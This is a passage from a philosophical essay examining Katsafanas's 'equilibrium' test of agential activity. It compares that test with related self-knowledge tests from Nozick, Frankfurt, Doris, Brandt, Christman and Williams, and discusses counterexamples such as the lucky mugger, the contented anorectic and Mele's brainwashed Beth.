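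The last rule concerns the size of an action, which can be as small as making a sandwich or as large as bringing up a child. An agent can be passive in a long undertaking while she is active in many of its parts. Suppose Bill has been a vegan for ten years. He thinks he does it for the animals, but he took it up, and has kept it up, mostly to feel superior to his brother, a butcher. Bill would be dismayed to learn this and would no longer approve of his veganism, so he is passive in being a vegan. At lunch today he chose the lentil soup because he felt like soup. Nothing he could learn about himself and his brother would make him regret that choice, so he was active in making it.

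Bill's approval of some parts of the project would not survive knowledge of his motives. Last Christmas he refused a cake that his grandmother had baked for him. He would have liked to eat it and refused only because he was a vegan. His rivalry with his brother therefore helped cause the refusal too, and if he knew this he would wish he had taken a slice. The active parts are the ones Bill could approve of whatever he thought of the project. A person can therefore be active in her individual actions for most of a decade and still be passive in the larger project they belong to.

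### Augustine's pride

An obvious worry is that the inspection of motives never ends. In the *Confessions*, written around the year 400, Augustine examines himself for love of praise and observes that people are often vain about their contempt for vanity. Suppose a man gives money to the poor, finds some pride among his motives, and is ashamed of it. He then notices that he is proud of having been so honest with himself. He can become ashamed of this second pride, then proud of being ashamed, and so on.

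Katsafanas cannot dismiss the worry, because it comes partly from his own rejection of Suspension. If reflecting does not free people from their motives, then any approval a person reaches by reflecting also has motives behind it. It seems that she would have to examine those motives too before her approval could count. But that examination would also come from motives, which she would have to examine in turn, and so on. If being active required finishing this process, nobody would ever be active. Frankfurt faced a similar regress over desires about one's desires.

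An agent can be in equilibrium without anyone inspecting her motives, because equilibrium depends only on whether she would still approve of her action if she knew them. A bridge can be strong enough to carry a forty-ton lorry even if no lorry has ever crossed it. In the same way, Amy's approval of her sandwich is stable if it would survive her learning her motives, even if she never thinks about them.

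The regress does not come back inside the counterfactual, even if the agent's approval there has a motive of its own. Suppose that in the closest world in which the charitable man knows everything about his gift, he still approves of it, but out of pride in taking the truth so well. That pride need not pass a test too, because the test concerns the motives that led to the gift, and he had given the money before this pride existed. Once an agent has acted, the motives that produced her action form a definite collection, however many further motives she acquires by thinking about them. If an earlier pride helped the man approve of the gift beforehand, and so helped bring it about, it is already part of *M*.

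This reply stops the regress, but if the charitable man's informed approval comes from pride, it is not obvious why that approval should have the authority to make the gift his own. The question is more pressing when the motive that produced the action can still influence his informed judgement of it, as anger may.

The reply also has the drawback that Augustine could examine his motives every night and still be passive in most of what he did, while Amy, who has never wondered about herself, could be active in most of what she does. Reflection gives a person only evidence about whether she was active, and that evidence may be poor because the motives in question can affect what she finds. The jealous man would sincerely report that he approves of his anger and knows exactly where it comes from. On this account, an agent can be wrong about whether she was active and may have no experience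 that reveals the mistake.

### What the wording leaves open

Katsafanas states the test in two ways within a few lines of the 2018 handbook chapter. He first describes approval that is stable "given complete information" about the action's etiology, but his numbered statement of the account refers to "further knowledge" of the motives. Silk's summary of the 2013 book also uses "complete information". The two versions can give different results when learning only part of the truth would mislead the agent.

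Suppose a nurse reports a colleague for a dangerous mistake and believes she did it for the patients' sake. If she learned that she had also envied the colleague for years, she would be horrified and wish she had left the matter to someone else. The rest of the truth is that she had nearly kept silent out of cowardice, that the envy did little more than offset the cowardice, and that she acted out of concern for the patients. If she learned this too, she would approve again. Her approval therefore survives complete knowledge but not the discovery of her envy alone. She was passive if equilibrium requires approval to survive every addition to what the agent knows, and active if it requires approval to survive only the whole truth.

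Complete knowledge seems the better standard. The nurse's horror comes from a misleading selection of facts, and it would be strange if her part in the report depended on how somebody might have selected them. The word "more" in the definition of Disequilibrium also causes a problem that "complete" avoids. The closest world in which the jealous man knows more about his motives may be one in which he learns something trivial, such as that his jealousy began on a Monday rather than a Tuesday, and is just as angry as before. If we take the wording literally, then, hardly anyone is in disequilibrium. This is why the formula above includes the whole of *M*.

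Complete knowledge of every passing wish and mood that led to the sandwich might leave Amy too bored to approve of anything, but that should not make her passive. The word "undermine" in the definition of Equilibrium presumably rules this out. Knowledge undermines her approval if, given her values, she takes what she has learned to count against the action, not if it merely bores her. But Disequilibrium, as Leffler quotes it, requires only that she would no longer approve. On the strict wording, a bored Amy would therefore be in both Equilibrium and Disequilibrium, which cannot be what Katsafanas intends.

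Silk complains that Katsafanas needs to say more about what approval is. It might be a feeling, in which case it can be brief and shallow. In *The Nietzschean Self*, his 2016 book on Nietzsche's psychology, Katsafanas imagines being drawn to skydiving once in his life. He describes this as an "affective experience of approval" towards the thought of skydiving, but denies that he thereby values it, because the attraction passes.

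Approval in the definition of Equilibrium should not mean just a warm feeling. Bob may well have a warm feeling towards the drink while he is drinking, and he knows perfectly well why he is drinking, so further knowledge would not disturb the feeling. If that feeling were enough, Bob would be in equilibrium and as active as Claire, and the account would fail on one of the cases it is meant to explain.

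In the Cambridge chapter, Katsafanas suggests that approval is more like a judgement. He argues that a person who takes her deliberation to settle what she will do judges one outcome preferable to others, which involves aspiring to approve of what she does. Bob does not judge that drinking is preferable, so he is passive after all. But this seems to require too much of Amy, who made her sandwich without comparing it with anything. Either approval includes what she would say if asked, or the account applies only to people who have considered what to do. Katsafanas could accept the second option, since he claims only that reflective action aims at agential activity. But then he could not call Amy active for eating when she is hungry, unless she first considered whether to eat.

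It is also unclear how approval relates to values. Leffler reads Katsafanas as holding that people approve and disapprove of actions in virtue of their values. In *The Nietzschean Self*, Katsafanas interprets Nietzsche as holding that an agent values something when a drive disposes her to feel positively towards it and she does not disapprove of feeling this way. If that is also Katsafanas's own view, then approval depends on values, and values depend partly on the absence of disapproval. That is circular unless disapproval can be something simpler than a verdict based on one's values. A reviewer of the book suggests that disapproval is sometimes just the effect of a different drive, which would avoid the circle. But then the approval that determines whether a person was active would itself be an effect of some of her motives, and Katsafanas would need to explain why she should side with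 those motives against the others.

So far equilibrium has been something that an agent is either in or not in, but Katsafanas also wants activity to come in degrees. Robertson restates the condition in the 2013 book with the words "iff, and to the degree that" ("iff" means "if and only if"), and on Leffler's reading every action is active to some degree, and more so the closer it is to equilibrium. It is not obvious how to measure this. One person might approve strongly of what she does, but lose all of that approval after a single discovery. Another might approve mildly, whatever she discovered. A third might lose half of her enthusiasm on learning the truth. The definitions do not rank these three. Also, if every action is active to some degree, then Bob's drinking must be, and he would have to approve of it a little. Perhaps he does, if approval can be partial and he sees some good in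 the drink.

Katsafanas's published statements differ on whether equilibrium is necessary for agential activity, sufficient for it, or both. The summary of his 2013 book on his university page uses "if", which makes equilibrium sufficient. On that wording, Amy is active when she makes the sandwich, but it does not follow that she is passive when she shouts about the pan, since there might be other ways of being active. Leffler notes that the book's definitions contain no "if and only if" and does not read them as a biconditional. But the numbered sentence in Katsafanas's 2018 handbook chapter uses "iff", which makes equilibrium necessary as well.

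Between the 2013 book and the handbook chapter, Katsafanas used almost the same test for a different purpose, to explain what makes an agent unified in Nietzsche's sense. In a passage quoted in Elliott's (2016) review of *The Nietzschean Self*, he says that an agent is unified if further knowledge of the drives and affects in the action's etiology would not undermine the agent's affirmation of the action. This version replaces "motives" with "drives and affects" and "approval" with "affirmation", and again states the condition with "if".

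Whether the account uses "if" or "if and only if" determines which counterexamples count against it. Suppose someone would approve of her action whatever she learned about her motives, yet seems to be a bystander to it. This case counts against both wordings, so Katsafanas has to show that she is active after all. Now suppose someone seems fully in charge of what she does, but would stop approving of it if she knew her true motives. This case counts only against "if and only if", because the "if" wording allows her to be active without meeting the condition.

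## Other tests that ask what survives self-knowledge

Katsafanas took the word "disequilibrium" from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick's test and several others work in roughly the same way as Katsafanas's. The philosopher imagines that a person learns more about the origins of, say, an action, a desire or a belief of hers, and considers whether it would survive. Sally, the soup-kitchen volunteer who partly enjoys feeling superior to her friends, passes Katsafanas's test because she would still approve of serving lunch, but she does not pass all of the others.

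In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick arrives at the idea through the problem of free will. He is less interested in whether we may punish people whose actions had causes before they were born than in whether such causes diminish them, leaving them "merely the playthings of external forces". He therefore looks for a way of acting that would preserve some of a person's value even if determinism is true.

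One candidate for free action is action that tracks rightness, much as knowledge tracks truth. *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), a handout for a course on Nozick's book, reconstructs the condition. Roughly, the person acts rightly from some motive, and if she considered the action from that motive, she would do it if it were mandatory and would not do it if it were forbidden. The handout objects that there is no reason only right actions should be free, and Nozick concludes that tracking is good to have but is not free will.

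Later in the chapter, Nozick introduces equilibrium. An act is in disequilibrium for a person if she does it or wants to do it, but knowing its causes would lead her not to do it or not to want to. It is in equilibrium if it withstands that knowledge. The act need not be right, so the contented swindler could pass this test, as he passes Katsafanas's.

Sally's result is less certain, because Nozick asks what she would do or want, and Katsafanas asks what she would approve of. Suppose that learning about her smugness makes her stop wanting to go on Saturdays, though she still thinks it was right to serve the lunches. Her volunteering is then in disequilibrium for Nozick and in equilibrium for Katsafanas. Bob's drinking passes Nozick's test, because he knows why he is drinking and still wants the drink, but he is passive for Katsafanas because he never approved of it.

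Katsafanas's test seems to give the better result in both cases. Losing the taste for something does not show that you never approved of it, and Bob's craving does not become his own project just because he understands it. But Nozick wants to know whether a person can face the causes of her action without backing away from it, and for that purpose her wish to stop matters.

Harry Frankfurt holds that a person is wholehearted when she is satisfied with the state of her will. This test involves no imagined discovery. Frankfurt first proposed that a person makes a desire her own by wanting it to be the one that moves her. But then something has to make this second desire her own, and a third desire would raise the same problem. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he answers that the series can stop when the person is satisfied with her will, meaning that she has no interest in changing it.

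Sally is presumably wholehearted about her Saturdays. So is Ruth, another volunteer, who approves of her own Saturdays only as acts of pure kindness. Ruth has the same smugness as Sally but has not noticed it, so nothing in her resists what she is doing. Katsafanas would count Ruth as passive, because she would stop approving if she learned of it, but Frankfurt has no obvious reason to treat her differently from Sally.

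Frankfurt adds that a person's satisfaction has to come from some appreciation of her own psychological condition. If this required her to know the whole truth about her motives, his view would be close to Katsafanas's. But he does not seem to require that much, so he cannot easily explain what was wrong when Amy shouted about the pan, since she was wholeheartedly glad to have spoken. Cases like hers are the best reason for also asking whether a person would still approve of her action if she discovered her motives.

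### What the discovery has to do

In *Talking to Ourselves* (2015), John Doris asks whether the person would have recognised the causes of her behaviour as reasons for it if she had known about them when she acted. If she would not have, Doris calls those causes "defeaters", because they defeat the claim that she was exercising agency.

The experiments that interest Doris involve causes that look nothing like reasons. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put a picture above the price list in a university coffee room where people paid into an honesty box, alternating weekly between flowers and a pair of eyes. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with the eyes. The result may not be reliable, since two meta-analyses that Northover and colleagues published in 2017 found that such pictures do not make people more generous. But the experiment still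 shows what a defeater would be, since hardly anyone would say that she paid for her coffee because there was a photograph on the wall.

Suppose a similar photograph hung over the sign-up sheet at the soup kitchen, and Sally would not have signed up without it. If she learned this, she would probably laugh, and she would still think she had done well to sign up. So she passes Katsafanas's test. But she would not accept the photograph as a reason for volunteering, so it is a defeater on Doris's definition.

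Sally's smugness is probably a defeater as well. She might admit that feeling superior explains why she likes Saturdays, but she would hardly offer it as a reason for giving people lunch. Her concern for the people in the queue was also a cause, though, and she does accept that as a reason, so the definition needs something more. If one unrecognised cause were enough to defeat agency, a sunny morning that made it easier to get out of bed would defeat it. If the recognised causes only have to be strong enough on their own, her smugness may not matter, and then we would need to know how strong her concern was.

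Doris uses defeaters mainly to state a sceptical problem. Psychologists have reported so many causes of this kind that we can seldom rule them out, so it seems we can seldom be confident that anyone is exercising agency. He responds by giving up the assumption that agency requires accurate self-knowledge, rather than by showing that defeaters are rare. On his view, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, and they often work out what those values are by explaining themselves to one another, even if inaccurately. Sally's Saturdays express her concern for hungry people, so they count as exercises of agency after all.

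This brings Doris's view closer to Katsafanas's than Doris's definition of a defeater suggests, since both give the person's values the deciding role. But Katsafanas does not have to treat every cause that is not a reason as a threat to agency. He can allow that a photograph or a good mood helped bring about the action, provided the person could learn this and still stand by what she did.

Richard Brandt's older test applies to desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which a person can do without a therapist. She repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt meant the process to be free of value judgements, so she is not to tell herself that the desire is shameful.

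On Brandt's test, whenever Sally feels the wish to outdo her friends, she pictures how little they notice and how quickly the pleasure fades. If the wish weakens after some weeks, it was irrational. Her wish to feed people might survive any amount of thinking about hunger, which would make it rational. Unlike Katsafanas, Brandt judges her two desires separately and does not judge the action they jointly cause. The facts she confronts also need not concern her motives, and could instead be facts about soup, for example.

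Brandt's test can also go wrong for Sally. If she keeps vividly picturing the smell of the kitchen and the man who once threw a bowl at her, her wish to help may fade too, without her ever judging it a bad wish. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, objects that he confuses conditioning, a process of association, with reasoning. On this criticism, he can distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational from irrational ones.

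Katsafanas can discount a loss of approval that comes from mere boredom, as with Amy's sandwich, because on his account the loss matters only if she thinks that what she has learned counts against the action. Brandt cannot discount it this way if he wants the process to be free of value judgements, because thinking that something counts against an action is itself a value judgement.

### Where the motives came from

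So far Sally has learned about her motives and about a photograph. She might also learn how she came to have these motives. Suppose her parents praised her whenever she was kinder than her sister and took little notice of her otherwise. She grew up caring about other people and liking to come out ahead of them.

An action has two kinds of history. The first is the motives behind it and how they influenced it: Sally's concern, her smugness, and whatever they did to get her to the kitchen on Saturday. Katsafanas counts this kind. The second is how she came to have those motives and the values by which she judges them. Her parents' praise belongs here. It helps explain her smugness, but it was never one of her motives, so *M*, the truth about her motives, does not include it. Nozick's test covers both kinds, because her parents' praise is among the causes of what she does.

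The border between them doesn't simply separate recent events from distant ones. If Sally first volunteered at fifteen to impress a teacher, that wish is a motive somewhere in the causal history of last Saturday's lunch, so "the motives in A's etiology", taken literally, would include it. It seems better to count only motives that were still at work when she decided to go, as Bill's rivalry with his brother still was after ten years of veganism. Otherwise a foolish reason for taking up the piano could make a pianist passive forty years later.

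John Christman's account of autonomy is about the second kind of history. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes it as starting from the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, which concern a person's attitudes to her own desires, and adding the process by which she acquired them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman gave in 1991. They say, in effect, that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

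- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

These conditions apply awkwardly to Sally at six. A child who craves praise would probably not resist becoming the sort of person who gets it, and it is hard to know what minimally rational reflection would be like for her. Mele also observed that the rationality requirement covered only the person's reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele that he wanted it to cover the person's present rationality too. In a reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that his focus on desires had been too narrow.

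In the later version of his test, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers whether an adult would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on how it developed. His example is a committed revolutionary whose devotion to the cause is due entirely to having been kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her commitment on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

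For Christman, being alienated from a trait means feeling constricted by it and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. Someone can be quite discontented without being alienated in this sense. Christman says that a person may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. Similarly, Sally may resent how her parents treated her sister and still be glad that she cares about people, and if so, she is autonomous with respect to that concern. But if she feels that her parents left her with her smugness and she wants to be rid of it, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

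Christman's distinction between a trait and its history resembles Katsafanas's distinction between an action and its motives. Sally can dislike where her concern came from without rejecting the concern, just as she can dislike her smugness without rejecting the lunches. But Christman judges one trait at a time, so he has no single verdict on Saturday's action. He also judges Ruth less strictly. If she is horrified by her smugness but doesn't feel alienated from her kindness, he counts her as autonomous in being kind, even though Katsafanas counts her as passive in serving lunch.

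Christman worries that reflection itself can do damage. He imagines a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering their relationship. Even if she is now more committed than before, the announcement may shake them both, and he thinks something similar can happen within one person. If Sally spent every Friday evening examining her childhood, she might be discouraged by Saturday without having discovered anything discreditable. She should fail a test of what survives self-knowledge only if she would lose her approval, or her attachment, because of what she learned rather than the effort of learning it.

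Bernard Williams's test applies to beliefs, especially those produced by other people's power. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he considers whether a group would give up a belief if its members properly understood how they had come to hold it. He does not think a belief is unsound just because someone's power caused it, since that would rule out almost everything learned in compulsory schooling. He therefore has to explain why beliefs taught in geography lessons pass the test and some other taught beliefs do not.

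He explains this through a series of reflections by people at the bottom of a society who believe that the system is basically just. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful party, whom he calls the instructors, trained them to. They see that the instructors have the authority to tell them so only if the system really is just. Then they notice that they can explain well why the instructors teach this without assuming that it is true. The instructors benefit from the system, and they may sincerely believe in their own authority because others trained them in the same way.

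Geography teachers have no comparable reason to teach falsehoods, and their lessons suggest other ways to check where a river is. The people at the bottom can find no such support for the claim that the system is just. Williams thinks that they then have no reason to accept what the instructors say, and that without this justification their disadvantages appear to result from mere power. If so, the arrangement was unjust even while they accepted it.

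Suppose that Sally's school, which a few rich families paid for, taught her that the poor should depend on charity and have no right to public support. If this teaching is her only reason for believing it, and the families gain from the belief by paying less tax, she may well give it up, so the belief fails Williams's test. She could still think that the people in the queue need lunch this Saturday, so her action passes Katsafanas's test.

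The difference matters more for a man in the queue who learned the same lesson at a poorer school. He thanks Sally warmly because he believes he has no claim to the meal. His motive is gratitude, and he would approve of thanking her if he knew this, so for Katsafanas he is active. Yet he might stop feeling grateful, and be rather angry, if he understood why his teachers had taught him to be grateful, even though this would tell him nothing new about his motives.

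It is less clear what failing Williams's test shows. Williams later used a version of it in his theory of state legitimacy to detect hidden coercion. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that it instead detects circular support for a belief, which can occur without domination. For example, someone might accept the state's justification of its power because the state's power over *other* people is important to her social identity.

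Sally could be such a person. Suppose the state treats people who claim benefits harshly, and she finds the rules fair because being on the respectable side of the line between claimants and everyone else is part of her sense of who she is. State power has then produced her acceptance of it, so her acceptance fails the test, even though nobody has coerced or indoctrinated her. Aytac's argument is about the legitimacy of states, and he notes that Williams framed the idea more broadly in the 2002 book. Still, it gives us reason to treat failing the test as evidence that a belief is badly supported, and to look for other evidence before concluding that somebody dominates the believer.

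### Stopping at the motives

Katsafanas could add the second kind of history to his account. Let *H* be the truth about how the agent came to have her motives and values. Equilibrium would then require both App(*a*, *V*, *B*) and App(*a*, *V*, *M* and *H*). That is, she approves of her action now, and would still approve if she knew what moved her and how she came to have those motives and values.

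This addition would achieve less than it seems to, because she would still judge *H* by *V*, the values she had when she acted, and *H* partly shaped those values. If the grateful man's teachers also taught him to trust them, he may be pleased to learn how much of his outlook he owes to them. Williams recognizes this problem, and says that almost anything will pass if people assess the history of a belief using only the beliefs they already have, but that the test adds nothing distinctive if they assess it from an entirely external point of view. His solution is to let people change their minds as they go, so that each reflection changes the beliefs they use in the next.

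Katsafanas cannot easily use that solution, because his test has to hold *V* fixed. If *V* could change during the reflection, he would have to distinguish changes that reveal something about the original action from changes that only replace one outlook with another.

Christman's solution is to exclude reflection under distorting conditions, which include torture, some drugs, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. This would probably handle the case of the grateful man, but it requires a view about which kinds of education distort reflection, and the man himself may not share that view. Katsafanas hopes to find a standard in what agents themselves aim at, so he has a special reason to avoid relying on one they might reject.

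Katsafanas's test also has an advantage in requiring knowledge only of one's motives, not of how one came to have them. Nobody chose the influences that first formed her values, and Sally might not care about hungry people at all if she had grown up next door. Some people find such thoughts disturbing and others do not. On Christman's test, someone who felt alienated from her own kindness by these thoughts would lose her autonomy with respect to it, even if her upbringing had been perfectly good. On Katsafanas's test, Sally's part in the lunches does not depend on how she reacts to learning about her childhood.

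A drawback of Katsafanas's test is that it gives two people with the same motives and values the same verdict, however they came to have them. Christman's revolutionary knows that she acts out of anger at injustice and loyalty to her comrades, and she is proud of both. When she remembers the kidnapping, she may want nothing more to do with the cause. But the kidnapping was not one of her motives, and the values that count are the ones she had at the time, so by this test she was active all along.

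## Cases the test may get wrong

The kidnapped revolutionary passes Katsafanas's test, though many people would hesitate to call her devotion her own. Critics have found other people who approve of their actions, and would still approve if they knew their motives, but who seem to have contributed too little to those actions. Katsafanas himself accepts a couple of verdicts that look just as strange.

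### Luck and steering

A mugger shoots at a man's head and misses, but the bullet ricochets and hits the man anyway. The mugger wanted to hit him and did, so nothing he could learn about his own motives would make him disapprove of his action, and he is active on Katsafanas's account. Leffler, who invented the case, thinks this is wrong because the mugger succeeded only through "reparatory luck", his term for cases where the agent's own efforts would have failed but some arbitrary outside circumstance makes up for it. He argues that an agent contributes nothing to the success of her action when that success depends on things she doesn't control.

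Suppose a mugger shoots at a man and misses, but the bullet ricochets off a wall and hits him. Firing the gun is as much the mugger's own action as it would have been if he had aimed well, or if the bullet had stuck in the wall. It would be odd if the bullet's path after leaving the gun could change how far he stood behind pulling the trigger. Hitting the man did depend on luck, but Katsafanas's test is about motives, and a ricochet isn't a motive.

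Requiring the mugger to know about the ricochet as well would not help. Suppose the test covered every cause of an action, as Nozick's does. An ordinary mugger would be delighted to learn of the ricochet, and so would count as active. One who prided himself on his marksmanship might be mortified, and so count as passive, although both men had exactly the same control over the bullet. A person's feelings about a stroke of luck are a poor measure of how much luck there was, which depends on facts such as whether he would still have hit the man if the wall had been a foot further back.

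Leffler has a fair answer to this. Katsafanas introduced agential activity as a genus and listed "agential control" and "direction by the agent" among its species. If they belong there, his account ought to respect what people think about control. But this answer counts against the list more than against the test. Katsafanas could drop control over outcomes from the list and lose some generality, but nothing he needs to explain Claire's or Bob's case.

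The problem is worse when the luck comes earlier. Leffler remarks that the same kind of luck lies behind many standard cases of "deviant causation", in which a desire and a belief cause the movement they would justify, but by the wrong route. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. If he is ruthless, he may approve of letting go and still approve after learning how it happened, yet he hardly let go in the way that Claire opens her books. Katsafanas can reply that his definition starts with an agent who *does* something, whereas the climber's hand merely slipped. That seems right, but the theory of action must still explain the difference, and Davidson despaired of spelling it out.

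Leffler also imagines a man who watches his own mind from a distance. Thoughts, feelings and desires come and go without his taking part. They lead him to act, and he approves of what he does. If he learns more about his motives, he does so just as passively, and he still approves. With different motives he would have acted differently, but not because he thought the other action better.

We need to know whether this man only *feels* like a spectator. People with depersonalisation, a condition in which one's thoughts or body seem to belong to somebody else, can drive to work well. Their own judgement guides the car as they check the mirror, judge the gap and change lanes, even if that judgement hardly feels like theirs. If the observer is like them, he is active but mistakenly believes he isn't, and Katsafanas already allows for such mistakes.

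Leffler means something worse, a man whose approval has no effect on what he does. Suppose the observer gives a beggar some money and approves of doing so. In a worse mood he would have walked past, and he would have approved of that too. Claire, by contrast, would have been annoyed with herself if she had gone out. The definition of Equilibrium doesn't distinguish her approval from the observer's, because it doesn't require approval to affect what a person does.

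The obvious repair is to require that it does, but Leffler rejects this kind of repair in advance. He says it would be ad hoc to add one clause to exclude the mugger's luck and another to exclude the observer's passivity, and that the account needs a deeper amendment. He doesn't propose one, because philosophers have not agreed on what control is. Even Joshua Shepherd's account, on which control is reliably causing the right result in a range of situations, has the same problem with the observer.

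His complaint about patches is fair to a clause about luck, which Katsafanas would have no reason to add except to deal with the mugger case. It is less fair to a clause about the agent's approval. Katsafanas argues on independent grounds that choices typically cause actions, and that anyone who deliberates takes her answer to settle what she will do. Requiring the agent's approval to help produce the action through her choice only makes explicit something he already believes. But he does need to state this requirement, because the observer is a counterexample to his account as written.

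Leffler offers a religious ascetic as a counterexample of the opposite kind. The ascetic fasts and prays for years without giving way, so he seems to have more self-control than almost anyone. Katsafanas's 2013 book uses ascetics as an example of people whose values conflict with will to power. Leffler infers that Katsafanas must call the ascetic passive, because he acts on values that he would have to reject if he reflected. Leffler finds this awkward, since the ascetic is still controlling himself even if his values are misguided.

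An ascetic can pass the test even if Katsafanas is right that will to power helps to cause everything people do, so that the ascetic fasts partly because he enjoys overcoming his hunger. Suppose one ascetic fasts because he believes that God has commanded it. He would be embarrassed to learn of his taste for struggle, but he would still think he ought to fast, much as Sally would still think she ought to serve lunch, so he is active. Another approves of fasting only as a complete surrender of his own will. He would be appalled to learn that he had been enjoying the struggle, so he is passive for the same reason as Ruth.

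The second ascetic's self-control doesn't show that Katsafanas is wrong about him. Arpaly's anorectic also refuses food very steadily, and hardly anyone takes that as proof that she is active. Leffler considers the reply that an ascetic might be active in each fast but passive in the ideology behind it, as Bill was active in choosing his soup and passive in being a vegan. He objects that assessing every layer of a person's motives would be too demanding, since somebody who values a glass of water because she is thirsty needs hardly any assessment. Katsafanas can agree about the water, because the thirsty woman can pass his test without anyone assessing her motives.

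So the ascetic is a weak objection to the test, but a better one to the stronger claim that nobody whose values conflict with will to power could stably approve of her actions. In his later doctoral thesis, *The Constitution of Constitutivism* (2019), Leffler briefly summarizes agential activity, refers back to his earlier article on it, and argues only against will to power, which he thinks generates most of the theory's normative conclusions.

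### The angry man and the contented anorectic

Two jealous men scream at their partners. The first is the man who thought Sarah's phone call looked furtive. If he understood why it looked that way to him, he would wish he had said nothing. The second knows that he is jealous and how jealousy affects him, and he thinks a man in love should be jealous and should shout about it.

Katsafanas accepts that the clear-sighted man is active. In the closest world in which he knows everything about his motives, he is still angry, because knowing why you are angry doesn't by itself calm you down. And while he is angry he approves of screaming.

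A critic will want to ask him again tomorrow whether he approves of screaming, because by then he may be ashamed of himself without having learned anything new. The anger seems to have made him scream and then kept him from seeing anything wrong with it.

The formula for equilibrium, App(*a*, *V*, *M*), leaves out the agent's emotional state, so it doesn't show where Katsafanas and the critic disagree. Let *E* be her emotional state when she acted, and *C* a calm one. Katsafanas requires App(*a*, *V*, *E*, *M*), meaning that she would approve if she knew her motives while her values and feelings stayed as they were. The critic requires App(*a*, *V*, *C*, *M*), meaning that she would approve if she had the same values, knew her motives and were calm.

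Counting only calm approval has drawbacks too. Suppose a clerk whose manager has belittled her for years loses her temper one afternoon and tells him what she thinks of him. While she is angry, she would approve of her outburst whatever she learned about her motives. An hour later her usual timidity returns, and she wishes she had said nothing. If only calm approval counts, her outburst was passive and her years of silence may well have been active. Some people will accept that result, but the critic can't have wanted it.

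A calm person also has motives in Katsafanas's wide sense, such as timidity, tiredness or a wish for a quiet life, and these affect what she notices and how she reasons. Because Katsafanas rejects Suspension, he can't say, as a Kantian could, that calm lets a person stand back from all her motives at once. He therefore has no reason to prefer the clerk's judgement at six o'clock to her judgement at five. Keeping *E* fixed follows from the rest of his view, and it fits the rule that the closest world differs only in what the agent knows.

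The remaining part of the objection concerns what counts as knowing one's motives while they are still affecting one. The first jealous man might be able to recite that jealousy makes phone calls look furtive and still see this phone call as furtive. If reciting is enough for knowledge, he too will keep approving of his action, and the test will miss the case that led Katsafanas to reject the Kantian view. If knowledge requires him to see the phone call as ordinary, he will probably be less angry, and *E* will have changed. Katsafanas needs this second, more demanding kind of knowledge, so he has to let *E* change wherever the emotion depended on a mistake that the knowledge removes. The clear-sighted man still passes, because his anger doesn't depend on such a mistake.

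Another case is a well-informed anorectic who will not later see things more calmly. She knows that her illness affects what she sees in the mirror and how she weighs eating a meal against gaining a pound, but she still defends her condition as the way she wants to live. Katsafanas accepts that she is active too.

He defends this by distinguishing a motive that influences an agent from one that changes her. Tom's dislike of his employee influenced him, but he still thought promotions should be fair, so he had a standard by which he would object to the dislike if he discovered it. A motive that changes an agent also alters her standards. The contented anorectic no longer has values that would lead her to object, so she would still approve of her action if she learned its motives.

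On this test, a motive seems to threaten an agent's activity while its influence is shallow but not once it is deep, which is an uncomfortable result. Imagine a woman whose illness makes her want to be thin, so that an ordinary lunch looks greedy to her. At first she still cares about her friends, her cooking and her health. She would be horrified to learn how the wish to be thin affects her, so she is passive when she skips lunch. A year later she has stopped caring about those things, and thinness matters to her more than anything. She would now approve of skipping lunch even if she knew all the facts, so the test counts her as active because her illness has progressed.

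But motives also change people in welcome ways. A man has a daughter, and for the first year his tenderness for her keeps him home on evenings when he would rather go out. He grumbles that he is no longer himself. Ten years later he would rather be at home. It would be strange to call him passive every evening he stays in because affection changed him.

Anyone who rejects Katsafanas's verdict on the anorectic has to say how her illness differs from the father's affection. Someone who agrees that the contented swindler is active can't answer that the illness is bad for her, since badness didn't count against activity in that case. A more promising answer is that she could not eat even if she chose to, as some patients discover when they try. Her approval would then make no difference to what she does, and the clause that excludes the detached observer would exclude her too. This is probably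 true of many real patients, but not of a woman who could eat if she decided to, knows all about her motives, and doesn't decide to. Katsafanas has to say that going without food is her own doing, and it is not clear that this is false. One can say it and still think that she is very ill and needs help.

### Values that arrive overnight

Leffler's most general objection is that Katsafanas gets things in the wrong order. People approve of actions based on their values, but they often have little control over those values. A politician or a priest may have manipulated them. They may give one value far too much weight, or cling to it by wishful thinking after someone has shown them that it is wrong. Leffler argues that a person who doesn't control her values doesn't control the judgements she makes with them either.

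A general requirement that agents have shaped their own likings is too demanding, because it leads to a regress like the one about examining motives. Leffler's point about the glass of water also counts against it, since a thirsty woman can be in control of drinking water without having shaped her liking for it. Being wrong about how much something matters doesn't seem to make much difference either. A father who cares far too much about tidiness is as active as anyone when he tidies the living room.

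Manipulation is harder to dismiss, because someone else has shaped the person's values. Philosophers of moral responsibility have argued for decades over Ann and Beth, two characters invented by Alfred Mele, whose story Cyr retells in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy and has thought carefully about why. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and remove all competing values. Afterwards Beth stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

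Many people think Ann is responsible for her late evenings and Beth is not responsible for this one. On Katsafanas's test, both women are equally active. Beth's new motives are the same as Ann's, a love of philosophy and perhaps some ambition, and she would be pleased to learn about them. The brainwashing, like the revolutionary's kidnapping, is not a motive, so the test does not take it into account.

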